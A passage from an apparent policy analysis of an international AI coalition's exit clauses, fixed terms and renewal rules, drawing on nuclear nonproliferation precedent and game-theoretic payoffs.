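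A coalition could make its exit clause harder to abuse by requiring a departing member to return what it received for joining. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to demand its return from any state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI coalition could lend chips to its members instead of selling them, and take them back from any member that left. A rival would then have to replace the chips as well as pay the member to leave.

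Members also need to know when their restraint will end. Finke proposes a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. Finke also considers simpler tests but finds that members or companies could manipulate them. For example, if the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

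A fixed term gives members a reason to cheat near the end. If they were sure the agreement would expire, they would lose no future cooperation by breaching it in its last year, and each might cheat earlier because it expected the others to cheat in that year. With Gan's payoffs, a government that values next year at 0.9 of this year will comply in the last year only if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 35 per cent.

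Under Finke's proposal, members that could not agree on conditions after five years could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a rival could block it by paying one member to vote against renewal, without having to persuade any member to leave. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough for the next phase. This would protect the agreement from a single holdout but give members outside that group less reason to sign.
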